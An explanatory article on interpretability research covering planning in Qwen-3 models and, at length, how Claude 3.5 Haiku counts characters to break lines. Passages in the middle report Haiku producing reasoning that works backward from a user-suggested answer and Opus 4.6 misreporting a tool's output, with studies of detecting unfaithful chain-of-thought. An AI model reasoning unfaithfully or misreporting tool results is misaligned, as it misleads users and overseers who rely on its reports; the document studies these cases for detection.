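Hanna and Ameisen studied planning in five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning).

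Their simplest test was the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" rather than "a" because the next word will be "accountant". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". The graphs contained features for "accountant" before the model had written the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying them by five made that choice more likely, but multiplying random features didn't help. The interventions had almost no effect when the correct article was "a", probably because "a" is the default.

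The graphs for rhyming couplets, by contrast, showed little planning at the start of the second line, although the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. Near the end of that line, features for the approaching line ending caused the model to attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. When the researchers removed the last word and steered the model towards the new sound, the model produced the new rhyme about equally often with the original line and the altered one. So these models lack the strong backward planning that Haiku showed with "rabbit", although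 the largest had some features for planning short phrases such as "in the night". Planning improved with size within this model family, but size may not be the only reason for the difference from Haiku.

### Images and written reasoning

Researchers have also applied the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a transcoder for each layer of Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images and text as input, and relies on human experts to turn the graphs into circuits. In the image generators that *DifFRACT* examines, influence shifts from text features to image features as the picture forms. The graphs also helped select features for changing the colour a model tends to give an object. This worked better than choosing features that are active together, but in one of the models, SD3.5-medium, the intervention still destroyed a third of the objects.

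Researchers can also use attribution graphs to check whether a model's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly. The graph showed that Haiku divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new one.

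*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) turns this idea into a detection method that traces selected words in the reasoning and builds a compact graph for each sentence. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studies what training for reasoning adds to a model. Its graphs include only features for the difference between the original and the retrained model. What the original model already did becomes part of the connections between these features, so the graphs are simpler but don't fully account for an answer.

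### Newer production models

Anthropic has since used interpretability in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) was the first to include tools from mechanistic interpretability. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes an investigation with attribution graphs built from weakly causal crosscoders instead of a CLT.

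Automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a software tool's output when it was surprising. In one case, the correct answer to a maths problem was 491 and the tool returned 492, but Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was misleading the user on purpose.

The graph suggested a more innocent cause. Opus 4.6 had already worked out the answer while reading the question, where an "ends in 91" feature was active. When it reported the result, it attended to both this earlier calculation and an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output, and the earlier calculation outweighed the tool's output.

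This explains where the number came from, but not everything about the model's state. Features for deception and mistakes became active after Opus 4.6 wrote "491". When Anthropic had the model continue the conversation as the user, it produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?". Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.6 didn't insert the number to deceive, but then recognised that its report was misleading. The card describes no intervention on the two competing features, so the explanation of the number has less support than the one for 36+59.

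## What did the graph show about line breaking?

Line breaking, like addition, requires a model to calculate with numbers, but here none of the numbers appear in the prompt. The tokens Claude 3.5 Haiku receives carry no information about their length in characters, so the model must have learned those lengths in training.

Suppose that the line width is $k$, the current line has $c$ characters so far, and the next word needs $\ell$ characters, including the space before it and any punctuation attached to it. Haiku should predict a newline when

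$$c + \ell > k$$

In the aluminum example from Gurnee and colleagues, $k$ is 50 and $c$ is 42. $\ell$ is 10, counting the space before "aluminum" and the period after it. Since 42 + 10 is 52, which is more than 50, the word doesn't fit, and Haiku gives the newline a probability of 0.79. If the sentence called for "tin" instead, the word would fit.

Haiku also has to infer the width from the line breaks, each of which narrows the possibilities. The researchers give the example of the Gettysburg Address wrapped at 40 characters. The first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34 characters, and adding "fathers" would have made 42, so the width must be between 34 and 41. The second line has 40 characters, which leaves only 40 and 41. The fourth line has 37, and adding "men" would have made 41, so the width is 40.

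Gurnee and colleagues didn't establish how close Haiku comes to this ideal reasoning. It might use the longest line so far, for example, or an average that favours recent lines. At every width they tried, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line. Even if it counted perfectly, it would still make some errors because it sometimes predicts the wrong next word.

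Other models vary widely in this skill. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and checked whether each model's top prediction at the end of a line contained a newline. The Gemma-2 models were right 71% to 78% of the time and the GPT-2 models only 12% to 20%. Pythia-410m scored 64%, far ahead of the larger GPT-2 XL, so size doesn't explain the difference. T-Tech suspects the training data matters more, including how much formatted text it contains.

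Llama-3.1-8B needs more context than Haiku seems to. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested it at widths of up to 300 characters. Its line breaks missed the correct width by 13.5 characters on average, and by 32.9 when it had seen only one to three earlier lines. Haiku may therefore be an unusually favourable case. Gurnee and colleagues suggest they found such a clear mechanism partly because Haiku performs the task so well.

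### Reading the graph

The graph for the aluminum prompt uses the crosscoder with 10 million features, which also covers what attention heads write to the residual stream. The main groups of features are:

| Features | Where they are active | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Token length | Layer 0 | Short, medium or long |
| Character count | Layers 1 and 2 | 42 |
| Line width | Newline tokens | About 50 |
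| Characters remaining | About a third of the way through the model | 8 |
| Planned next word | End of the prompt | "aluminum" |
| Break predictor | Late layers | The word doesn't fit |

The calculation starts with the lengths of individual tokens. In layer 0, Haiku has features for short, medium and long words, with overlapping ranges. Some common tokens activate none of these features, probably because the features for those tokens also represent their length. Haiku adds up the lengths to get the character count on the tokens of the current line. On a newline token, it adds them up to get the length of the line that just ended, counted from the previous newline.

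The features for character count and line width together activate features for how close the line is to its limit, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary detectors. Boundary detectors don't depend on which word comes next, so they would be just as active before "tin" as before "aluminum".

The model takes the next word into account at the last step. A late feature is active when the next word would make the line too long, and its two strongest inputs are the boundary detector and a "say aluminum" feature. The late feature has more influence on the output than any other in the graph. It makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely.

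The "say aluminum" feature therefore helps delay the word "aluminum". Haiku has to predict the next word before it can determine whether to start a new line, much as it picks "rabbit" before writing the second line of a couplet, though here the word's length matters rather than its sound.

The researchers also published transcoder graphs of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B on a line-breaking prompt, which anyone can explore on Neuronpedia.

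### Features for and against a break

The late feature in the aluminum graph belongs to a family of break predictors, which are active only when the most likely next token is longer than the space remaining. Haiku also has break suppressors, which are active when the next token would only just fit and make a newline less likely.

In the example, eight characters remain on the line. "Aluminum" activates a break predictor. "Copper", which needs seven characters including its space, should activate a suppressor. "Tin" needs only four, so it may activate neither. Suppressors are probably useful because, with eight characters left, a newline would be correct for most long words, and Haiku needs some way to detect the exceptions that barely fit.

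Some features in both families also make long tokens less likely in general. This is sensible because Haiku's prediction of the next word may be wrong, and if the line continues, that word has to be short enough to fit.

Capital letters complicate the comparison because Haiku's tokenizer can mark a capital with a separate token that takes up no space on the line. If the next word is "Aluminum" and the line has no room for it, the marker alone would still fit, but it has to stay next to the word. Break predictors sometimes activate in these cases, so their activation can depend on more than the length of a single token.

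Haiku doesn't seem to use the more general method of giving the newline the probability of every word that is too long to fit. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a prompt, Haiku's probabilities for the next word at the same point in the text were quite different. They didn't study how Haiku handles several plausible next words of different lengths, or words made up of several tokens. The graph explains the aluminum case well partly because a single word dominates the prediction.

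### The failed first attempt

The researchers later identified three reasons why their first attempt, with only probes and patching, had made little progress.

Haiku represents character count and line width separately, but the researchers hadn't thought to distinguish them, so they trained probes for quantities such as a combination of the current position and the width. A probe for such a combination may work to some extent even if the model doesn't use any corresponding variable.

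They also didn't know which tokens to probe, because they hadn't expected Haiku to represent the line width only on newline tokens. A probe on the other tokens of a line would miss it. This arrangement is efficient because attention heads can retrieve the width from the newline at any later token where it's useful.

Other models may store lengths in a similar way. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts with three random strings of equal length (30, 40 or 50 characters). They replaced the activations at the closing delimiters of the first two strings with activations from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The closing delimiter of a string therefore has the same role as the newline at the end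 of a line.

The third problem was that they began with one-dimensional linear regression, which searches for a single direction along which a quantity increases. Haiku represents its counts along curves, so one direction captures only part of the representation, even when the regression predicts the count well.

This experience is good evidence that features can help researchers find the right question, but it isn't a controlled comparison of the two methods. Another team might have guessed the variables correctly. T-Tech and Todd et al. later found the character count in open models with ordinary linear probes, but they already knew from the Haiku study what to probe for.

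### From a graph to the variables

When Gurnee and colleagues first computed an attribution graph, they saw several edges from the previous newline to features that predict a newline. The edges showed that something about the previous line mattered, but not what Haiku compared it with. QK attributions showed the comparison by pairing a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters with a feature for a current count of 35 to 50 characters. This pairing led the researchers to the attention heads that make the comparison.

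The researchers had the right features but were confused about what many of them represented. Dozens seemed vaguely related to newlines or wrapped text, and reading the passages that activated them didn't make the differences clear. A reader can see from a passage that a feature is active near the end of a line, but is unlikely to notice that the line has reached 42 characters or has room for eight more.

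The researchers built a synthetic dataset to separate the effect of a word's position in the line from the effect of its meaning. They took varied prose, removed the newlines, and wrapped it again at widths of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150 characters, always breaking between words. This gave 28 versions of the same text, with a given word at different places in the line in different versions. The researchers also know the exact character count, line width and characters remaining at every token.

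The researchers then calculated each feature's average activation at each character count and found ten features whose activity changed smoothly and strongly with the count. The same approach separated features that would look alike in a dataset with a single line width. For example, three features are all active between roughly 20 and 45 characters into a line, but one responds at every line width, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active on lines that are nearly full.

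Another family of features, easy to dismiss as generic newline features, is active after a line has ended early and tracks how much space was left on it. These features do little for line breaking, but they help Haiku predict the first word of the new line. If the previous line stopped with eight characters to spare, the next word was presumably too long to fit.

Automatic labels have the same weakness as labels based on reading examples. T-Tech looked for position features in public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. Many features were active over a limited range of positions, including one in Llama that peaks about 62 characters into the line. The automatic descriptions of these features often sounded plausible but missed their role in tracking position. T-Tech could recognise that role only by plotting activity against position.

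The researchers used the synthetic text as they had used the 10,000 addition problems for arithmetic, varying a known quantity to see which features changed with it. They had already identified the features that mattered for one prediction from the graph, and the dataset let them work out what those features measure across many texts.

### Several features for one count

The graph also suggested that individual features were the wrong unit for describing a count. Two character-count features were active on "called", the last word of the aluminum prompt. One seemed to respond to counts between 35 and 55, and the other to counts between 45 and 65. The true count was 42, slightly below the second range, so these limits are approximate.

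Neither feature is precise enough to show whether "aluminum" fits. At a count of 40, the word, its space and its period would exactly fill the line, and at 42 they would be two characters too long. A feature that responds to a range of 20 characters can't distinguish these counts just by being active. Its strength carries more information, but if its activity rises and then falls over the range, the same strength can occur at two different counts. The relative strength of two overlapping features can distinguish them.

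Gurnee and colleagues often saw several count features active at once, with different strengths. Each is a separate node in the graph with its own edges, and more count features appear on the word before "called". Researchers can combine them into a supernode labeled "character count", but this would hide the relative strengths that distinguish 42 from 40. Because the features overlapped, Gurnee and colleagues suspected that they were samples from a single continuous curve.

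## What shape does the character count take inside the model?

To find out whether the overlapping features trace a curve, Gurnee and colleagues ran Haiku on their synthetic text and averaged its layer 2 residual stream over all tokens with the same character count. This gave them one vector for each count from 1 to 150. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. The first six directions accounted for 95% of the variance.

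In this six-dimensional space, the 150 points form a curve that looks like a helix in the first three directions and twists in a more complicated way in the other three. The curve is one-dimensional because the count alone determines a position on it, but it can only bend this much in a space with more dimensions. Each point is an average, so the activations for individual tokens are scattered around the curve.

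### Four descriptions of the same object

Gurnee and colleagues describe the representation in four ways, each of which gives a different method for reading the count from an activation:

| Description | What gives the count | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Ten crosscoder features | Which features are active, and how strongly | Finding the representation in the first place |
| A six-dimensional subspace | Where the activation lies within the subspace | Changing the count in an experiment |
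| A curve in that subspace | The nearest point on the curve | Understanding how the model builds and transforms the count |
| 150 probes, one per count | The probability the probes assign to each count | Analysing the weights of single attention heads |

An activation's direction within the curve's subspace indicates the character count, and its length within that subspace indicates how certain the estimate is.

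The four descriptions agree only approximately. For example, the ten features rebuild the average activations with small errors. Six directions capture 95% of the variance in the averages, but only 82% of the variance in the weights of the 150 probes.

### How two features locate a count

At most counts, two of the ten features are active. As the count rises, one feature weakens while the next strengthens, and their relative strengths determine a position between them.

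Suppose that feature A is strongest at a count of 40 and feature B at 60. Between these counts, let their activations be $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, where the angle $\theta$ rises steadily from 0 to 90 degrees:

| Count | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 42 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 58 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 60 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Feature A is about equally active at character counts of 38 and 42, but at 42 feature B is also active, while at 38 the feature before A would be active instead of B. Doubling the activations of A and its active neighbor leaves their ratio unchanged, so their overall strength can represent something else, such as confidence.

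The reconstruction adds the two decoder vectors in these proportions. If the decoders are perpendicular and equally long, their sum moves along a quarter of a circle as the count rises from 40 to 60. Haiku's neighbouring decoders aren't perpendicular, so the arcs have a different shape. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from only the ten features, the reconstruction closely followed the original curve, with slight kinks near the decoder vectors. They compare it to a spline, a smooth curve made by joining short segments.

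Features for higher counts are active over wider ranges, a pattern called dilation. One likely reason is that small errors add up over a line. If the model typically misjudges each token's length by one character, and the errors are independent, its total is typically off by two characters after four tokens and by four after 16. High counts are also rarer. Only very wide lines reach 140 characters, so precision there would improve fewer predictions. The 150 probes also respond over wider ranges at higher counts, so the crosscoder alone is unlikely to cause the dilation.

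### Why not a straight line, or 150 directions?

The simplest way to store a count would be along a single direction, with a longer vector for a higher count. To distinguish 41 from 42, the model would need a gap between them larger than the noise in its activations. With equal gaps, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and such a large range causes problems in a transformer. With a smaller range, the model could not reliably tell neighbouring counts apart.

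Normalization makes this worse because it mostly preserves a vector's direction, not its length. Seen from the origin, even an infinitely long straight line covers at most 180 degrees. If 150 counts shared that angle equally, neighbours would be only 1.2 degrees apart. Equally spaced points on a line would be even closer in angle towards its ends.

GPT-2 learns one vector for each token position, and these vectors have a similar arrangement. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023) describes their shape. Gibson (2025) found that the vectors' lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions and suggests that this stability helps the model handle normalization.

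At the other extreme, the model could give each count its own perpendicular direction. This would keep the counts separate but use 150 dimensions for one variable, in a residual stream that also has to carry all the model's other information about the text. It would also handle noise badly. The direction for 42 would be no closer to the one for 43 than to the one for 140, so the representation wouldn't reflect that mistaking 42 for 43 is a much smaller error than mistaking it for 140.

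A curve in a few dimensions balances capacity against resolution. Its vectors can all have a similar length, with neighbouring counts represented by similar vectors and distant counts easy to distinguish. The more the curve bends, the longer it can be within the same space, and the further apart neighbouring counts can lie. A variable with a smaller range can be represented in fewer dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues studied characters remaining at values below 40, where two directions capture 92% of the variance. Several dimensions also let attention heads rotate one count relative to another, which they do to detect the end of a line.

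### Where the ringing comes from

The drawback of this compromise is visible in the cosine similarity between the vectors for different counts, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Neighbouring counts have a high similarity. As the counts get further apart, the similarity becomes negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in the average activations, the probes and the feature decoders, and call it ringing, after the ripples that appear around a sharp peak in signal processing.

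Ringing follows from fitting many points into a few dimensions. Consider $n$ points on a circle, where the similarity $f(d)$ of two points depends only on the number of steps $d$ between them. Suppose it is high for neighbours and zero for all other pairs. These values form a matrix $X$ with entries $X_{ij} = f(i-j)$. In $n$ dimensions, there are vectors with exactly these similarities. An eigenvector of $X$ is a pattern that the matrix rescales without changing its shape, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The best approximation in fewer dimensions keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

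Each row of $X$ is the previous row shifted by one step, and the eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves around the circle. The first is constant. Then come a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle, a cosine and a sine that complete two, and so on. The eigenvalue for $m$ cycles is

$$\lambda_m = \sum_{d=0}^{n-1} f(d)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi m d}{n}\right)$$

which is a Fourier coefficient of $f$. Adding up all the waves gives back the original similarities. If one keeps only the constant, the two one-cycle waves and the two two-cycle waves, the points fit into five dimensions, and their similarity becomes

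$$f_5(d) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\lambda_0 + 2\lambda_1\cos\left(\frac{2\pi d}{n}\right) + 2\lambda_2\cos\left(\frac{4\pi d}{n}\right)\right]$$

Gurnee and colleagues did this with 150 points, but 12 are enough to see the effect. Arrange them like the hours on a clock, and let each have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with all the others. Then $\lambda_m = 1 + \cos(30° \times m)$, so the three largest eigenvalues are $\lambda_0 = 2$, $\lambda_1 \approx 1.87$ and $\lambda_2 = 1.5$. For points three steps apart,

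$$f_5(3) = \frac{2 + 0 - 3}{12} \approx -0.08$$

The similarity of a point with itself is now only 0.73. Dividing by this number gives the cosine similarities:

| Steps apart | 12 dimensions | 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.15 |

The peak is wider, and beyond it the similarity is first negative and then positive. In the full sum, the faster waves cancel the slower ones everywhere except near the peak. Without the faster waves, some of the slower ones remain visible.

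The same calculation explains the shape of the curve. Apart from a constant, the coordinates of point $i$ are proportional to

$$\cos\frac{2\pi i}{n}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi i}{n}, \quad \cos\frac{4\pi i}{n}, \quad \sin\frac{4\pi i}{n}$$

As $i$ goes around the circle once, the first two coordinates complete one turn and the last two complete two turns. In a three-dimensional picture, the curve looks like a circle with ripples.

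### How well the derivation fits Haiku

Unlike this example, Haiku's count has a beginning and an end, and it dilates, so the similarity of two counts doesn't depend only on the distance between them. Waves still describe it well. Gurnee and colleagues fitted Fourier components to the count curve, and these components explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of PCA components, which explain the most variance possible.

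A simulation arranged 100 points in a loop on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, and the similarities between them showed two rings. A narrower zone of attraction made the curve bend more and increased the ringing. Haiku's representation changes in the same way from layer 0 to layer 3, as the similarity between probes becomes more sharply peaked and the ringing becomes stronger.

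In three dimensions, the simulated curve resembles the seam of a baseball. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found curves of this shape for colours, dates and the years of the 20th century. They propose that the cosine similarity between two vectors may encode the distance between them along the curve. But because of ringing, points six steps apart in the 12-point example are more similar than points four steps apart, so similarity is a reliable guide to distance only for near neighbours.

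*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces such curves back to the training data. How often two months are mentioned near each other depends mainly on the time between them, whichever months they are. The paper proves that if word co-occurrence frequencies have this symmetry, simple word embeddings arrange the words along sine and cosine waves. Months form a closed loop, and historical years form an open curve with ripples. The slowest waves have the largest amplitude, so a plot of only the top two directions shows a smooth arc or circle, and adding a third reveals the ripples.

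Their theory also explains how a linear probe can read the count accurately even though the representation isn't a straight line. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a steadily rising function, and the probe only has to learn the weights. In their model, the squared error for a one-dimensional variable shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of directions available to the probe. A successful linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the representation is a straight line.

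The proofs apply to word embeddings, although the predictions also match how large language models represent months and years internally. A character count isn't a word and has no frequency of its own in the training data, so this theory doesn't directly explain how Haiku acquired its curve.

### What a helix in PCA is evidence for

PCA can produce waves even if nothing in the data oscillates. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes these "phantom oscillations", which can result from noise or from data that varies smoothly over time or space. Typically, each component has its own frequency, and the slower waves explain more of the variance. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss the same problem in neuroscience and warn that the most intuitive reading of a PCA plot can be misleading.

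The count curve has these typical signs. Its helical shape is good evidence that Haiku represents nearby counts similarly and distant counts differently, but it isn't evidence that the model calculates with sines and cosines or that anything in the task repeats. The shape also doesn't show whether the model uses this subspace at all, which Gurnee and colleagues determined through interventions.

Ringing can also be described as interference between features that share too few dimensions, without any reference to geometry. Such interference can be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examines a small model in which interference from "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas" when both words are present. When "Christmas" is absent, the interference from all the months together almost cancels out.

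*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) distinguishes between concepts that share dimensions because they are related and concepts that share them only to save space. The character count seems to involve both. The overlap between 42 and 43 is useful, because a count that is wrong by one is nearly right. The faint similarity between counts that are far apart has no obvious use and is probably a side effect of having only six dimensions.

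### Are the ten features an arbitrary choice?

The division into ten features comes from the crosscoder, and a different dictionary might divide the same curve differently. A larger one might use more, narrower features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, demonstrated this by training SAEs of several sizes, including ones with 4, 8 and 24 features, to reconstruct points on a circle. Each feature covered an arc, and the larger SAEs used shorter arcs, which slightly lowered their loss.

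If this continued in a real dictionary, new features might divide common curves more finely instead of representing rarer properties of the text. Michaud and colleagues simulated the effect with a single curved feature among many ordinary ones. In an extreme case, an SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million different properties. They couldn't determine whether this happens in practice. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, adding features soon stopped helping.

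Gurnee and colleagues compared crosscoders of three sizes and found that the larger ones did not divide the character count more finely. All three divided it into very similar ranges, with the same gradual widening, and the angles between the decoders were also fairly consistent. They conclude that this division is "in some sense canonical", and hypothesize that the start of the line anchors it. On a circle, one could shift every arc by the same amount and get an equally good division, but a line of text has a fixed first character.

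The crosscoders did show some feature splitting, in which several features take the place of one. For example, the three features for counts between roughly 20 and 45 differ in how they respond to line width. The ranges are therefore more stable than the exact set of features.

Results from other variables are a reason for caution, because they show that an SAE doesn't have to divide a curve into neighbouring ranges. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B to see how they represented continuous variables such as years and temperatures. For years, most of the SAEs learned some features for the decade and others for the last digit, each active once every ten years. Bhalla and colleagues argue that several divisions can be equally valid, and that this may be why SAEs from separate training runs often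 contain different features.

They also found that SAEs used many more features for a curve than it had dimensions, and some were redundant. Ten features for a six-dimensional curve is few by comparison. Six features that spanned the space could in principle be enough, but the sparsity penalty favours a larger set of which only two or three are active at once.

The agreement between the three crosscoders is good evidence that dictionary size matters little here. But all three were crosscoders trained on the same model, so another type of dictionary might divide the count differently.

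Networks can also divide a continuous variable without any dictionary. In one image model, about ten neurons each detect curves in a certain range of orientations, although two neurons could represent the angle by its sine and cosine. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes a first attempt to reproduce this in a toy network, with features arranged around a circle. The network developed discrete units, but the researchers warned that the finest division may have been a failure of training. Haiku's ten ranges come from the crosscoder, so they don't show that Haiku itself divides the count into units.

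### Table rows and place cells

Haiku represents some other quantities in a similar way. Line width has its own family of features with overlapping ranges. In Markdown tables, where vertical bars separate the cells, Gurnee and colleagues found features on the bars for particular rows and columns. They also trained probes for row and column numbers on larger tables. The similarities between the probes showed ringing, and the probes' weights formed the baseball-seam shape. A model needs this information to predict, for example, whether the next cell should contain a number or text.

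Gurnee and colleagues also compare the count features to place cells, neurons in mammals' brains that are active when the animal is in a particular location. As an animal runs along a track, its place cells become active one after another, much as the count features do along a line of text. Dilation has a biological parallel too, because brains represent larger numbers less precisely.

The researchers call these analogies imperfect. A place cell is a physical part of the brain, while a count feature is a unit in a separate network trained to keep few units active. Michaud and colleagues' SAEs produced similar overlapping ranges on a plain circle, so the ranges may partly reflect the method. Dilation is a stronger parallel because it also appears in the probes, which have no sparsity penalty. The causes could still differ, since an animal can use sight and movement to locate itself, while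 Haiku has to add up token lengths.

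## How does the model compute with these curves?

Gurnee and colleagues found a geometric explanation for each step of line breaking: counting the characters, working out how many more will fit, and comparing that number with the length of the next word. The explanation for the second step is the clearest, and it makes the counting easier to understand, even though the counting happens earlier in the model.

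### Rotating one curve against another

Using the attribution graph, the researchers found an attention head, which they call a boundary head, that activates the boundary detectors. Its attention score for the previous newline depends on how the line width stored there compares with the character count on the current token.

A circle is enough to show how this comparison works. Suppose the model represents both quantities on the same circle, at $\omega = 2$ degrees per character, so that 150 characters cover 300 degrees. The vector for a count $c$ is

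$$u(c) = (\cos\omega c,\ \sin\omega c)$$

and the vector for a width $k$ is $u(k)$. Their inner product is $\cos(\omega(k-c))$, which is largest when the line is exactly full. To detect the boundary earlier, the head's QK matrix can include a rotation $R$ by $\omega\delta$ degrees, which turns the vector for $c$ into the vector for $c+\delta$. The score becomes

$$u(k)^T R\, u(c) = \cos(\omega(k-c-\delta))$$

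and peaks when exactly $\delta$ characters remain. In the aluminum example, a head with $\delta = 8$ moves the count of 42 from 84 degrees to 100 degrees, which is where the width of 50 lies. Only the difference between width and count appears in the formula, so the same head works for lines of any width.

If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the head could only scale the numbers, shift them and multiply them:

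$$(ac+b)(dk+e)$$

For any given width, this is a straight-line function of the count. It can rise or fall, but it can't peak at a chosen distance from the end of the line. The simplest case is the product of count and width:

| Characters remaining | Score after rotation, any width | Product, width 50 | Product, width 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.77 | 1,100 | 7,200 |
| 18 | 0.94 | 1,600 | 8,200 |
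| 8 | 1.00 | 2,100 | 9,200 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 2,350 | 9,700 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 2,500 | 10,000 |

The product also doesn't separate distance from width, so a 100-character line with plenty of room left scores almost three times as high as a full 50-character line.

This argument rules out representing each quantity as a single number, but it doesn't rule out every representation without a curve. If the vectors also contained a constant, the head could add the products $k \times 1$ and $-c \times 1$ to get $k - c$. That score has no peak, but it falls steadily as the line fills up, so a model could use it to detect the end of the line. Rotation is one possible solution, so the evidence that Haiku uses it has to come from the model's weights.

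A steadily rising score suits some tasks. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a small attention model to output the largest number so far in its input. If the numbers lie along a single ray, larger ones get higher scores, so the head attends to the largest. In the trained model, one direction accounted for 70% of the variance in the number representations and largely determined where the head attended. The rest of the representation was curved and mainly served to identify the number. A boundary head, by contrast, has to respond to the distance between two quantities, which a ray alone can't provide.

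### Evidence for the rotation

The probes for character count and line width point in quite different directions in Haiku's residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues report that the probes' cosine similarity peaks at only about 0.25, when the count equals the width. After the probes pass through the boundary head's QK weights, their similarity peaks close to 1, when the count is slightly smaller than the width. A random head in the same layer produces almost no pattern, so the alignment is specific to the boundary head.

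The real curve is more complicated than a circle. To shift it by $\delta$ characters, a single matrix has to move every point along the curve by the same amount, and for most strongly bent curves no such matrix exists. One does exist for a curve made of sine and cosine waves. If the coordinates come in pairs $\cos m\omega c$ and $\sin m\omega c$, the matrix rotates each pair by $m\omega\delta$ degrees, and the score becomes

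$$\sum_m \lambda_m \cos(m\omega(k-c-\delta))$$

where $\lambda_m$ is the strength of each wave. All the waves peak at the same distance, and the faster ones make the peak narrower. With only the slowest wave, a distance that is off by five characters lowers the score by 1.5%. A wave four times as fast falls by 23% over the same distance.

Haiku's count curve has this form only approximately, but a good curve for counting needs more than ripples. The points in the researchers' simulation also formed a rippled curve, yet in general no matrix slides that curve along itself.

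The ringing in the count representation carries over to the attention scores, which rise slightly at some wrong distances. The softmax suppresses these false peaks. Suppose the newline scores 10 at the right distance and 1.5 at a false peak, and the other tokens together weigh as much as one token with a score of 5. The newline then gets 99% of the attention at the right distance and 3% at the false peak.

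The mechanism also works with other separators, such as double newlines or vertical bars. The QK circuit handles the distance, and the OV circuit separately copies the type of separator.

### Why are several boundary heads necessary?

The output of each boundary head lies almost on a straight line, and its position along that line depends mostly on how much the head attends to the newline. If this attention peaks at a certain distance from the end, the head gives similar outputs at two distances, one on each side of the peak. For example, one of Haiku's boundary heads can't distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17.

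Haiku solves this problem with several heads that have different offsets. These heads usually come in sets of about three, found in several layers. In one comparison of three heads, the first kept the two curves aligned, the second matched each count with a larger width, and the third matched it with a smaller one. In a correctly wrapped line, the count never exceeds the width, so the third head's score should keep rising until the line is full.

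An invented example shows how the heads complement each other. Suppose heads A, B and C respond most strongly at 4, 11 and 18 characters remaining, and each response falls by 0.1 per character on either side of its peak until it reaches zero. Head A writes to the right along a horizontal axis, C writes to the left along the same axis, and B writes upwards:

| Characters remaining | Head A | Head B | Head C | Sum (horizontal, vertical) |
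|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | (0.9, 0.4) |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | (0.6, 0.7) |
| 11 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | (0, 1.0) |
| 14 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | (−0.6, 0.7) |
| 17 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | (−0.9, 0.4) |

Head B gives 0.4 at both 5 and 17, but the sums of the three heads' outputs are far apart, only because the heads write in different directions. If all three wrote in the same direction, the total would be 1.3 in both cases. The sums also form an arch, although each head's output varies only along a straight line.

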